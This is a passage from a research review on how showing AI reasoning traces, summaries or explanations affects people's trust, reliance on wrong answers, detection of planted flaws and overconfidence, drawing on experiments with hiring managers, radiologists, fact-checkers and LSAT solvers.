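|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| One-sided explanation | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 43 of the 51 wrong ones. The trace group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came mostly from people who found the trace unhelpful, who rejected about four in five of the wrong answers. With the two-sided explanation, however, the people who found it helpful were the ones who could tell the difference.

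People's feeling that they had followed a trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers they judged and for 51 of the 100 wrong ones.

People rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so the figures don't show that finding a trace helpful caused them to accept the answer. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. Others may have rejected an answer out of caution because they couldn't follow the trace, and been right to do so, since half of the answers were wrong. With a model that is usually right, the same caution would lead them to reject mostly right answers.

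### Hiring with information the AI lacked

In the science problems, readers usually had nothing to check the AI's answer against. But people often know something relevant that the AI was never given, such as a fact about their own situation. A preregistered experiment in 2025 tested how displayed reasoning affects people who have such knowledge.

In the experiment, 752 people played a hiring manager and decided whether to hire a series of candidates. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended hiring or rejecting each one. The model received only the candidate's scores for education and work experience, each from 1 to 5, and the results of some earlier hiring decisions. The participants also received a message with relevant information that the AI didn't have. They earned $4 plus a performance bonus of up to $6.

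The scores were not enough to decide every case. In one of the prompts given to the AI, two earlier candidates had identical scores, but the company had hired one and rejected the other. A participant with extra information therefore sometimes had good reason to overrule the AI.

About a third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendation, another third also saw brief reasoning, and the rest saw longer reasoning. In one example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate with the lowest education score and average experience. In the brief version, it argued that the company had previously rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education. The longer version added two more arguments from earlier decisions. The AI didn't mention in either version that it might be missing something.

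People who saw reasoning agreed with the recommendation about 81.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for those who saw only the recommendation. The extra information raised the accuracy of people's decisions by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with the brief reasoning, and 15.0 points with the longer version.

The researchers conclude that displayed reasoning makes people trust the AI too much and disregard what they know. The direction of the effect supports this, but its size is modest. People who saw the longer reasoning lost about a sixth of the benefit of their extra information. The brief version produced most of the effect, so whether people saw any reasoning mattered more than its length.

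The design also rules out waiting time as an explanation for the effect of the brief version. Reasoning takes time to appear on the screen, and a wait might by itself make an AI seem thoughtful. People who saw no reasoning therefore saw a message saying that the AI was thinking, which stayed on the screen for as long as the brief version took to appear.

### How the two results fit together

Readers were in very different positions in the science problems and the hiring decisions, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A high-school graduate who can't solve a physics problem has little to lose by reading a trace, because even a vague impression of whether the steps fit together is better than no information. A hiring manager who knows something the AI doesn't can be worse off for reading the reasoning, because it addresses only the facts the AI had.

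An invented example shows how this can lower accuracy. An AI recommends the right decision for 70 of 100 candidates. The manager has information that reveals the mistake in 20 of the other 30 cases. If she overrules the AI only in those 20, she makes 90 right decisions. If persuasive arguments stop her from overruling it in 4 of them, she makes 86. The arguments may be true but incomplete, and she may understand them perfectly, but they still lead to four more wrong decisions by drawing her attention away from the information that reveals the mistakes.

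People who ask a chatbot for advice often need information that the model can provide, but they also have information about their own situation that it lacks. If someone with a headache forgets to mention that they fell last week, the model's reasoning will cover only the symptoms they typed in. Reading it could teach them a good deal about headaches and still make them less likely to think of the fall.

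The results from the science problems also fit this account. People who said they knew the answer did worse when they saw a reasoning trace, while people who couldn't solve the problem did better.

Another possible explanation is that the two experiments showed people different kinds of text. Participants in the hiring experiment saw a model's rewrite of Gemini's reasoning rather than the raw trace. For the longer version, the researchers asked the model to give three reasons that supported the decision, written as if the AI were still making up its mind. The result read like a trace but argued for only one side. In the science experiment, the one-sided explanation was also the only text that led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer-only group did. The persuasive style of the text could therefore account for some of the harm in the hiring experiment. Showing raw traces to people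 who have private information would help separate the two explanations.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A medical experiment found that seeing an AI's reasoning does not always harm people who know a lot. In the experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

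Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the AI's diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that explanation. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed 30.4% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for those who saw little or no explanation, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. The reasoning evidently didn't help them catch more mistakes, but it did no clear harm either, and they were somewhat more willing to follow right diagnoses. This resembles the result for traces in the science experiment, though these readers were specialists with an average of 13.6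 years of medical experience.

The radiologists also did not seem to examine the reasoning closely. They followed the AI's diagnosis 94.0% of the time when it was right but the step-by-step reasoning contained an error, and 90.8% of the time when both were right. They may have recognized the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

Part of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, and 15 when it didn't. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 can add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score, a large part of the 7-point difference. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of the reasoning. They note that this excludes the cases where advice could have made the most difference. In a separate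 analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step reasoning. Each group in the comparison had only about 24 radiologists, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning helped apart from the better advice.

The list of five diagnoses led radiologists to accept wrong answers much more often. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, again depending on whether the explanation was accurate. The lists were about as long as the step-by-step reasoning, around 200 words, so length doesn't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel every possibility is already on it. The AI also made more mistakes in this format, and they may have been harder to recognize.

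The list of alternatives and the two-sided explanation in the science experiment both mentioned that the AI's first answer could be wrong, but only the two-sided explanation argued against that answer. The list gave reasons for each diagnosis and none against the first. Readers may need to see an objection before they doubt an answer.

The hiring and radiology results can both be right, because the two groups had different kinds of knowledge. A radiologist's training covers the same facts as the AI's reasoning, so radiologists can check whether a scan shows what the text claims. The hiring managers knew something that the reasoning didn't cover, so checking the reasoning wouldn't have helped them. Other medical research also suggests that expertise gives some protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier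 studies, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice.

### Tutors and fact-checkers

Expertise protected people less consistently in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring. It compared tutors with people recruited online and varied whether the AI's suggestions came with written reasoning, highlighted text, both or neither. Written reasoning significantly increased reliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting had no notable effect. This is the clearest recent result against displaying reasoning, and it matches earlier findings on short arguments for LSAT answers.

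Tutors relied on wrong suggestions less than the online participants did, both overall and when they saw only the AI's suggestion. With written reasoning alone, the difference was no longer significant (75.0% for tutors and 79.7% for online participants). The gap may well have narrowed by chance rather than because of the reasoning, since tutors again relied on wrong suggestions less when highlighting accompanied the reasoning (71.8% against 83.9%).

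In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check factual claims with the help of an AI. The AI's reasoning was either correct or incorrect, and it expressed certainty, uncertainty or neither. People trusted the AI more and took its advice more often when the reasoning was correct, which suggests they were responding to more than the presence of text.

Participants also took the advice more often when the reasoning sounded certain and less often when it sounded uncertain. This helps them only if the model sounds certain when it is likely to be right. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning that appeared at once, after a delay or only when the user asked for it. A study of 68 people could easily miss a small effect, but the result does not support the idea that watching an AI "think" in real time is what persuades people.

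People can still accept wrong answers when the reasoning is clearly formatted. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that highlighting parts of the reasoning can help people recognize right answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive. Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 people and found that participants preferred reasoning organized into plans or smaller problems. Participants also showed high trust and little willingness to check the reasoning in those formats.

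## Whether readers notice flawed reasoning

People can use displayed reasoning to recognize a bad answer only if they notice flaws in the reasoning. Acceptance rates don't measure whether they notice well, because a person can reject an answer without finding anything wrong in the reasoning. Some researchers have therefore inserted mistakes into AI reasoning and asked people whether they saw any.

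### Planted mistakes in moral judgments

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, with 800 American online workers, in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behavior was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The 400 situations came from a test set that human annotators had already labeled. For each situation, the team prepared one version with a verdict that matched the label and one with a verdict that did not.

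The team had GPT-4V write the reasoning and told it to describe only what it could see or read and to include every important step. A second model and two human checkers confirmed that the reasoning was free of errors. For most of the situations, the team then planted one mistake. They deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on (an omission), rewrote one so that it conflicted with an earlier step (a contradiction), or added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported (an invented detail).

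People answered yes or no when asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
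| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |

The 15.5% in the top row are false alarms, so the gap between each flawed version and the clean one is more informative than the raw rate. The gap is about 54 percentage points for contradictions, 51 for invented details and only 24 for omissions.

Even these rates may overstate how often readers notice errors, because participants learned from the question that there might be one. A person reading a chatbot's reasoning at home has no such reminder. Participants also didn't have to say what the error was, so some who answered "yes" may not have noticed the planted mistake.

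### Disagreement with the verdict

An appendix to the paper gives the same error reports separately for verdicts that matched the annotators' label and verdicts that didn't.

| Reasoning | Reported an error: verdict matched | Reported an error: verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

People reported more errors when the verdict went against the label, even in reasoning that had none. Reports rose by 23 points for clean reasoning, 17 for omissions and 27 for the other two flaws. People were hardly any better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, since the gap in reports between the two stayed much the same. For contradictions, the gap was 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it didn't.

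Such reports aren't necessarily careless, since a person who is sure that the behavior was fine may conclude that an argument against it must contain a mistake. But this kind of scrutiny does little to help a reader find out whether an answer is right, because it starts from an opinion about the answer.

Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match). Park and colleagues conclude that people trust a model when they like its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. "Regardless" is too strong, because flaws also lowered trust considerably, though by less than a verdict that didn't match the label. With clean reasoning, average trust was 4.45 when the verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't. Among the matching verdicts, a contradiction in the reasoning lowered trust to 3.10 and an invented detail lowered it to 3.02.

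People who missed a planted mistake trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who read clean reasoning (3.23), while those who reported an error trusted it less (1.99). People wouldn't be expected to lower their trust because of a mistake they hadn't seen, so the problem here is that they missed it. The researchers also couldn't control who noticed the mistake. Some people probably reported an error because they already distrusted the verdict, as the 27% false-alarm rate suggests.

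Moral questions make this especially likely, because nearly everyone has an opinion about the answer before reading the argument. A person who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule has no such opinion and might report fewer errors, both real and imaginary.

### Missing steps

Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice. Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture, but with a missing step they have nothing to compare. Suppose an AI reasons that a man is cutting the lock off a bicycle, that thieves steal bicycles by cutting locks, and that his behavior is therefore wrong. The AI hasn't considered whether the bicycle is his. A reader who also assumes it isn't, without realizing it, will find the argument complete.

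People often leave out obvious steps, so not every gap is a flaw. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing sentence was too obvious to state. The human checkers also disagreed about which chains were clean, mostly over borderline omissions. The 39.4% figure may therefore make readers look somewhat worse at noticing flaws than they are.

The team collected reasoning from six models on 200 situations and had GPT-5.2 check it for the same three flaws. Omissions were the most common flaw in every model. The team reports them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning chains, but this is hard to reconcile with a separate check that found flaws of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains. The larger figures are probably percentages of the flaws found rather than of all chains.

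Even the 23% figure is unreliable. With the same instructions, the automatic judge also flagged 20% of the chains that people had confirmed were free of mistakes, so a model that made none could have scored nearly as badly. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on 92% of a sample, though. Omissions may well be the most common flaw in this sort of reasoning, but the study doesn't reliably show how common they are.

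If 20 of 100 reasoning chains had an omission and the other 80 were clean, people who reported errors at the rates in the experiment would flag about 8 of the flawed chains and about 12 of the clean ones. They would miss most of the flaws, and most of the chains they flagged would be clean.

AI models have similar trouble. Park and colleagues put the same general question to six models, which caught 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a further test, a judge model caught 31% of omissions with the general question and 79% when it also received definitions of the three flaws. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the clean chains. The researchers didn't test whether the same instructions would help people.

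This weakness is a problem for reasoning summaries, which leave out most of the trace. Readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues nevertheless saw fewer gaps in summaries than in full traces. People seem to judge whether the text reads smoothly, and a well-written summary can read smoothly even when a step is missing.

### Confident and doubtful wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains, using hedged wording such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and confident wording such as "definitely" and "without doubt" in others. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed with tone.

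These figures must include the clean chains, although the paper presents them as rates of detecting flaws, because they are below the average of about 58% for the three kinds of flawed chain. Confident wording therefore made people report fewer errors overall, and some of the reports it prevented may have been false alarms. The researchers found the effect was strongest for omissions, where there was a real flaw to report. The ten-point difference between hedged and confident wording is larger than chance would usually produce, but the smaller difference between hedged and neutral wording could easily be noise.

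In the fact-checking experiment, Sun and colleagues ended some of the AI's explanations with a sentence expressing certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with a sentence expressing hesitation, and the rest with neither. People accepted the answer 96% of the time after the certain sentence, 91% with neither and 84% after the hesitant one. Their confidence in their own decision followed the same order.

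Each participant saw every combination of wording and correct or flawed reasoning, so the sentence did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound, but it swayed participants anyway. They had little way of knowing that it was arbitrary, and it would be sensible to take such a remark seriously in conversation with another person.

Using a model's comments on its own steps to judge whether they are correct may be sensible with real traces as well. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, broke 1,260 AI reasoning texts into steps and had other models label what each step did and whether it was correct. Three of the five models that wrote the texts were reasoning models. In their traces for math and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that the model followed with an approving comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those followed by an expression of uncertainty and 45.6%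 of those followed by a negative comment.

A reader who grows wary at "I'm not sure about this" is therefore responding to real evidence that the step may be wrong. The evidence is weak, since more than a fifth of the steps that the models approved of were wrong. A summarizer can also remove it before the user sees it, by dropping the comment or restating the step in an even tone, and Park's results suggest that readers would then be less likely to object.

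### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Readers who notice a flaw in the reasoning should be more careful about the answer, but they can also end up rejecting an answer that is right. Sun and colleagues' experiment seems to show this, although they don't describe it that way.

In the paper's only printed example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answers that it isn't. The flawed version of the reasoning first places Miami in California, then corrects this to the Atlantic and reaches the same answer. The answers appear to have stayed correct throughout. The researchers took their claims from a dataset with known answers and describe changing only the reasoning, and participants commented on reasoning that looked wrong although the answer seemed right.

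People accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it was flawed. With 68 people each judging three answers of each kind, that is about 16 extra rejections out of 204. If all the answers were right, every rejection was a mistake, and the flawed reasoning made people's judgments worse by the measures used in the acceptance experiments.

Their caution was reasonable. Someone who didn't know where Miami was would have good reason to doubt an AI that put it in California, whatever the AI concluded. One participant wrote that the mismatch "made me more wary". But a reader can be right to doubt a source that gets a basic fact wrong and still end up rejecting a true statement.

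Most people know where Miami is, which probably explains why 86% accepted the answer anyway. *AI Knows Best?* describes earlier research in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubting the decision. The same mistake might reduce acceptance far more if the question were obscure and readers had only the reasoning to judge the answer by.

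The experiment can't show whether readers would have been equally suspicious of a wrong answer, which is when suspicion is useful. The paper's discussion also states that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none would have, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no group who saw no reasoning.

### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Layout might help readers find mistakes by making the structure of an argument easier to see. Lim and colleagues tested this with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the team kept only the problems it had answered correctly in all six. They then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say that there was none.

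| Format | Overall favorite, of 50 people | False alarms on correct texts | Picked the step with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of subproblems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| The majority solution from several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

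The paper's main claim is that people prefer reasoning presented as plans or subproblems but find errors better in plain text. The evidence is strongest for plans. Participants found 95.5% of the errors in plain text but only 57.1% in the format that began with a plan, which was also the most popular format. A plan may draw readers' attention to whether the model followed it, but a calculation can follow the plan and still be wrong.

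Subproblems did nearly as well as plain text for finding errors but led to more false alarms. The false-alarm rates are based on very few judgments, because each person checked each format only once and about half of the texts were correct. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to 2 false alarms in 26 texts and 5 in 24, and a difference of three students is weak evidence against a format. The difference in popularity is also weak evidence, since plans beat plain text by two votes.

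People's opinions about which format helped them did not match how well they checked the reasoning. Sixteen people said subproblems best supported critical evaluation, and 6 chose plain text. But participants made more false alarms with subproblems than with plain text and found no more errors. They also said they would rely most on the plain version, which they rated 4.04 out of 5, so in this case the format they trusted most was also the one they checked best.

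Readers did far better here than in Park's experiment, where they reported at most 69% of the planted mistakes even though they didn't have to locate them. The two tasks have little in common. Lim's texts had about four steps on average, and a student can check a sum by redoing it. A real trace can run to thousands of words and contain several abandoned attempts. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose long traces called them repetitive and poorly organized. They lost track of which premises supported which conclusions when the text revised an earlier step or jumped to a new point. Some looked for faults in the initial plan, others in the key assumptions or in repetitive passages, and several had to search the web to check a step. The 95.5% is best read as what educated people can do with a short text about a problem they could solve themselves.

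### Waiting and visible effort

Reasoning text usually appears while the user waits, and the wait itself may suggest that the model is working hard. Buell and Norton studied this effect in *The Labor Illusion* (2011), using simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait over one that returned the same results instantly, as long as the slower site showed signs of the work it was doing.

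Whether people could watch a service search mattered more than how long they waited. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, recount that Buell and Norton tested waits of 10 to 60 seconds. People valued the service more at every length when they could watch the search, though their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew. The number of sites the service actually searched made no difference. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found a similar effect with human workers, whose customers perceived more effort and valued the service more when they could see the process.

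Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Efendić and colleagues from 2020, in which people judged algorithms' slow predictions to be less accurate than fast ones. They thought prediction was easy for a computer, so they took a long delay as a bad sign.

People can take a chatbot's delay as a sign that it is thinking. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. While waiting, they saw only a pulsing cursor, with no reasoning displayed. They rated the replies as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and slightly less useful after 2 seconds than after 9. Their trust in the information didn't differ significantly. Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay and described its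 effect, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% suspected a technical problem.

A display shown while the user waits can encourage the same interpretation. In the study by Cox and colleagues, a panel showed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. The panel only described the chatbot's intentions and contained no work on the problem, but one participant wrote that it helped them trust "that it was taking its time to answer me seriously".

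Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect outside the laboratory. On compar:IA, a website run by the French government, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of generating a new one. A new answer typically took about four seconds to appear in full, while a replayed one usually appeared in a fraction of a second. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

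Voters could also tick reasons for their choice. When a text appeared all at once, they were 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, although the words were identical. As with tone in Park's experiment, presentation changed how often people reported a fault without changing whether the fault was there. Text that appears gradually may suggest effort, or it may just be easier to follow, and the votes aren't enough to tell which. Part of the difference came from the contrast with a rival answer that was still being written, but replays drew fewer thumbs-up even when both answers were replays.

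Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage. The site showed neither answer until both models had started, so visitors couldn't tell which model had paused longer before writing. This may explain the apparent conflict with the result from Tan and colleagues. But each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

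These experiments all concern answers or statements of intent. Sun and colleagues varied the timing of the reasoning itself and found no significant differences in acceptance, which was 89% when the reasoning appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay and 88% when people had to click to see it. The hiring experiment gave people the same wait with and without the brief reasoning, so it is better evidence that the text itself has an effect. Nobody has yet tested whether a wait makes readers miss more mistakes.

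### Which flaws matter

A reader who finds a mistake still has to work out whether the answer depends on it, and in a long trace it usually doesn't. A model that Lee and colleagues studied miscalculated the molecular weight of part of a molecule, wrote "Wait", and corrected the figure in the next line. That error would be a poor reason to reject the answer.

Lee and colleagues traced which steps led to which conclusions. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not contribute to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. At these rates, a reader could expect about four out of five wrong steps to be harmless.

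These are estimates of how the argument reads, and other models did most of the labeling. The automatic links between steps matched links drawn by people only moderately well, and a missed link would make a harmful error look unused. The links in the text are the ones that matter to a reader following the argument, but they reveal little about what influenced the model internally. That influence, measured separately, followed a different pattern.

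The planted-error experiments therefore measure both whether people notice a flaw and whether they discount the answer because of it, and people can do one without the other. Lim and colleagues measured noticing most strictly, because participants had to find the flawed step. Answers to Park and colleagues' yes-or-no question also reflect dislike of the verdict. Park's ratings of agreement and trust and Sun's acceptance rates measure discounting. People discounted flawed reasoning in both experiments, and in Sun's they seem to have done so when the answer deserved to be accepted.

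Judging whether the flaw matters is the hardest part and has the least evidence. Lim and colleagues asked participants how an error they had found affected the final answer, but their main results don't include the responses. They do report that agreement on which step led most directly to the answer ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The readers in Levy's deletion test were also barely better than chance at picking the step that had influenced a later one. If people can't tell which steps an answer depends on, they can't tell whether a mistake made the answer wrong or was discarded along the way.

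A short summary leaves out most of the mistakes the AI discarded, but it may also leave out the mistake that determined the answer. A full trace is more likely to include that mistake, along with several others that don't matter. None of the three experiments can show which display serves readers better, because none showed people both harmless and harmful errors and recorded whether they rejected only the answers that the errors made wrong.

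## How displayed reasoning affects people's view of their own performance

A reader who misses a flaw in an AI's reasoning may accept a bad answer and also believe that they have worked the problem out. People's judgment of their own work is separate from their trust in the AI. A student may trust a chatbot only moderately and overrule it on a few questions, yet still be far too sure of the answers she hands in. Her trust affects whether she accepts the chatbot's next answer, while her view of her own work affects whether she checks it again, asks for help or stops there.

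### Ease of reading as a cue

People often judge their work by how hard it felt, so someone who has struggled through a logic problem has a reason to doubt the result. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent AI answers remove this sense of difficulty, which would normally prompt people to check themselves. People can also mistake ease of reading, called processing fluency, for understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites 2005 experiments in which the psychologists Koriat and Bjork found strong overconfidence when study material felt fluent.

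*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) adds that people normally learn something about their ability from what they produce. A novice's essay usually shows the writer's inexperience, but with AI help it may read like an expert's, even though much of the skill belongs to the system. A reader who has followed every step of a displayed argument might similarly feel that they solved the problem themselves.

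In a workshop version of their study, Fernandes and colleagues suggest two more ways reasoning text could distort people's view of their own work. A long trace may use up the attention people need for checking, or it may lead them to commit to a conclusion before they think of an alternative.

Under the fluency theory, the display that people find easier to read should inflate their opinion of their own work more. Readers in the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues found R1's full traces much less clear than summaries. Where this is true, summaries should have the larger effect.

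### Scores and self-estimates

Fernandes and colleagues tested this with 559 people in the United States, who each solved ten LSAT-style problems beside an AI chat window. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. Everyone had to send the AI at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. The team picked problems on which the AI was right five times out of ten.

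| | Answer-only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people believed they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Mean confidence in each answer | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Calibration bias | +0.189 | +0.265 | +0.222 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

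All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. Their average Brier scores were worse than 0.25, the score they would have received by rating their confidence at 50% every time.

Both kinds of reasoning text raised trust by a small but statistically significant amount, about 0.2 points, but neither helped people judge how well they had done. In every group, people were only 5 to 7 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The correlation between people's estimated and actual scores was between 0.07 and 0.10, too low to distinguish from zero. It was low partly because most people's scores were fairly close together, but people who had done well evidently had little idea that they had.

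The results supported neither of the team's predictions, which were that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their performance and that any reasoning text would raise their scores.

### Why the full-trace group was the most overconfident

The full-trace group overestimated its score by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group did, entirely because it solved 0.72 fewer problems. The two groups' self-estimates were nearly identical, at 7.91 and 7.92.

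Calibration bias, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the same thing:

Answer-only: 0.807 − 0.618 = +0.189

Full trace: 0.811 − 0.546 = +0.265

Confidence rose by less than half a percentage point, while accuracy fell by about seven.

Most of the difference in Brier scores between the answer-only and full-trace groups also comes from their difference in accuracy. Someone who reports 81% confidence on every problem would score about 0.27 with the answer-only group's accuracy and 0.32 with the full-trace group's. The groups' actual scores were 0.289 and 0.342.

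Fernandes and colleagues write that full traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance, but their figures fit better with people doing worse with full traces and not noticing. That is still a problem, because someone who doesn't know they are doing worse has no reason to change how they work. But these participants would have found it hard to notice, because each of them saw only one format and had no other score to compare theirs with.

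### The different model and the button

The lower scores may be due to a difference in models rather than to seeing full traces. The other two groups used GPT-5, but OpenAI hides its full traces, so the full-trace group used the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The team chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the smaller model may have answered participants' follow-up questions less helpfully. Its traces may also have been harder to read or more misleading than those of a stronger model.

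The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer, while the summary group saw the summary and answer together. The team hoped that the pause would encourage people to think for themselves, and argues that the study therefore probably understates the harm from full traces. That may be true, but some people may also have misread the trace, chosen an option and never looked at the model's answer. A study could separate these explanations by using the same model for both displays, with and without the button.

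The answer-only and summary groups used the same model and had no button, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence about the effect of reasoning text. Their scores were nearly equal. The summary group overestimated its score by 0.22 problems more than the answer-only group did, but the margin of error is about 0.4 either way, so summaries could have slightly reduced overconfidence, increased it somewhat, or had no effect. The evidence that summaries raised trust is stronger. However, the summary group also had to rate the reasoning after every problem, and being asked repeatedly about its usefulness might have affected their later opinion of the AI.

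### Enjoyment and overestimation

The team looked for evidence of the fluency theory with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They tested two possible factors, trust in the AI and enjoyment, meaning how interesting and exciting people found the AI to use. On a scale from −3 to +3, enjoyment averaged 0.73 in the answer-only group and about 1.3 in both groups that saw reasoning.

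Reasoning text raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Among people with equal trust, those who enjoyed the task one standard deviation more overestimated their scores by 0.15 standard deviations more. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated effect through enjoyment of about 0.07 standard deviations, or about a seventh of a problem in a set of ten. That is roughly a fifth of the full-trace group's additional overestimation. Trust had no clear effect of its own once the analysis included enjoyment.

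The study did not establish that summaries increased overestimation, although the paper reports that enjoyment fully explains their effect on it.

People who enjoyed the AI more also tended to overestimate their scores more, but the analysis can't show that enjoyment was the cause. The team assigned people to a display but not to a level of enjoyment, and participants rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores. Those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed themselves more for that reason. Overestimation also depends on the real score as well as the self-estimate, so some of the people who enjoyed the AI more may have solved fewer problems. Enjoyment and trust were closely related (a correlation of 0.65), which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered.

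Enjoyment is also different from fluency, which the questionnaire measured more closely with separate questions about clarity and ease of use. Full traces significantly improved those ratings and summaries did not, but the difference between the two formats was not significant. Unlike the readers in Bhambri's experiment, these participants did not rate full traces lower than summaries on clarity and ease of use. People who saw reasoning reported less frustration than the answer-only group (about 29 out of 100, compared with 38) but found the problems just as mentally demanding. Overall workload did not differ significantly either, so the study gives little support to the idea that long traces exhaust readers.

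### How participants used the reasoning

Participants also described in their own words how they had used the AI, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into groups.

| Main use | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Took answers from the AI with little checking | 35% | 28% |
| Used the reasoning as a guide | 31% | 39% |
| Worked out an answer, then compared it with the AI's | 21% | 29% |
| Found the reasoning a burden | 10% | no such group |

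One person in the full-trace group called the AI "spot on" and wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another said it "guided me step by step" and made them more confident of choosing the right answer. The fluency theory predicts this confidence, although one comment can't show whether it was misplaced.

Some people avoided reading the full trace. One complained that the responses were "so incredibly long" that reading them thoroughly would take too long, and another asked the AI to "dumb it down" and shorten it. These readers made their own summaries, so some of the full-trace group may have read something similar to what the summary group saw.

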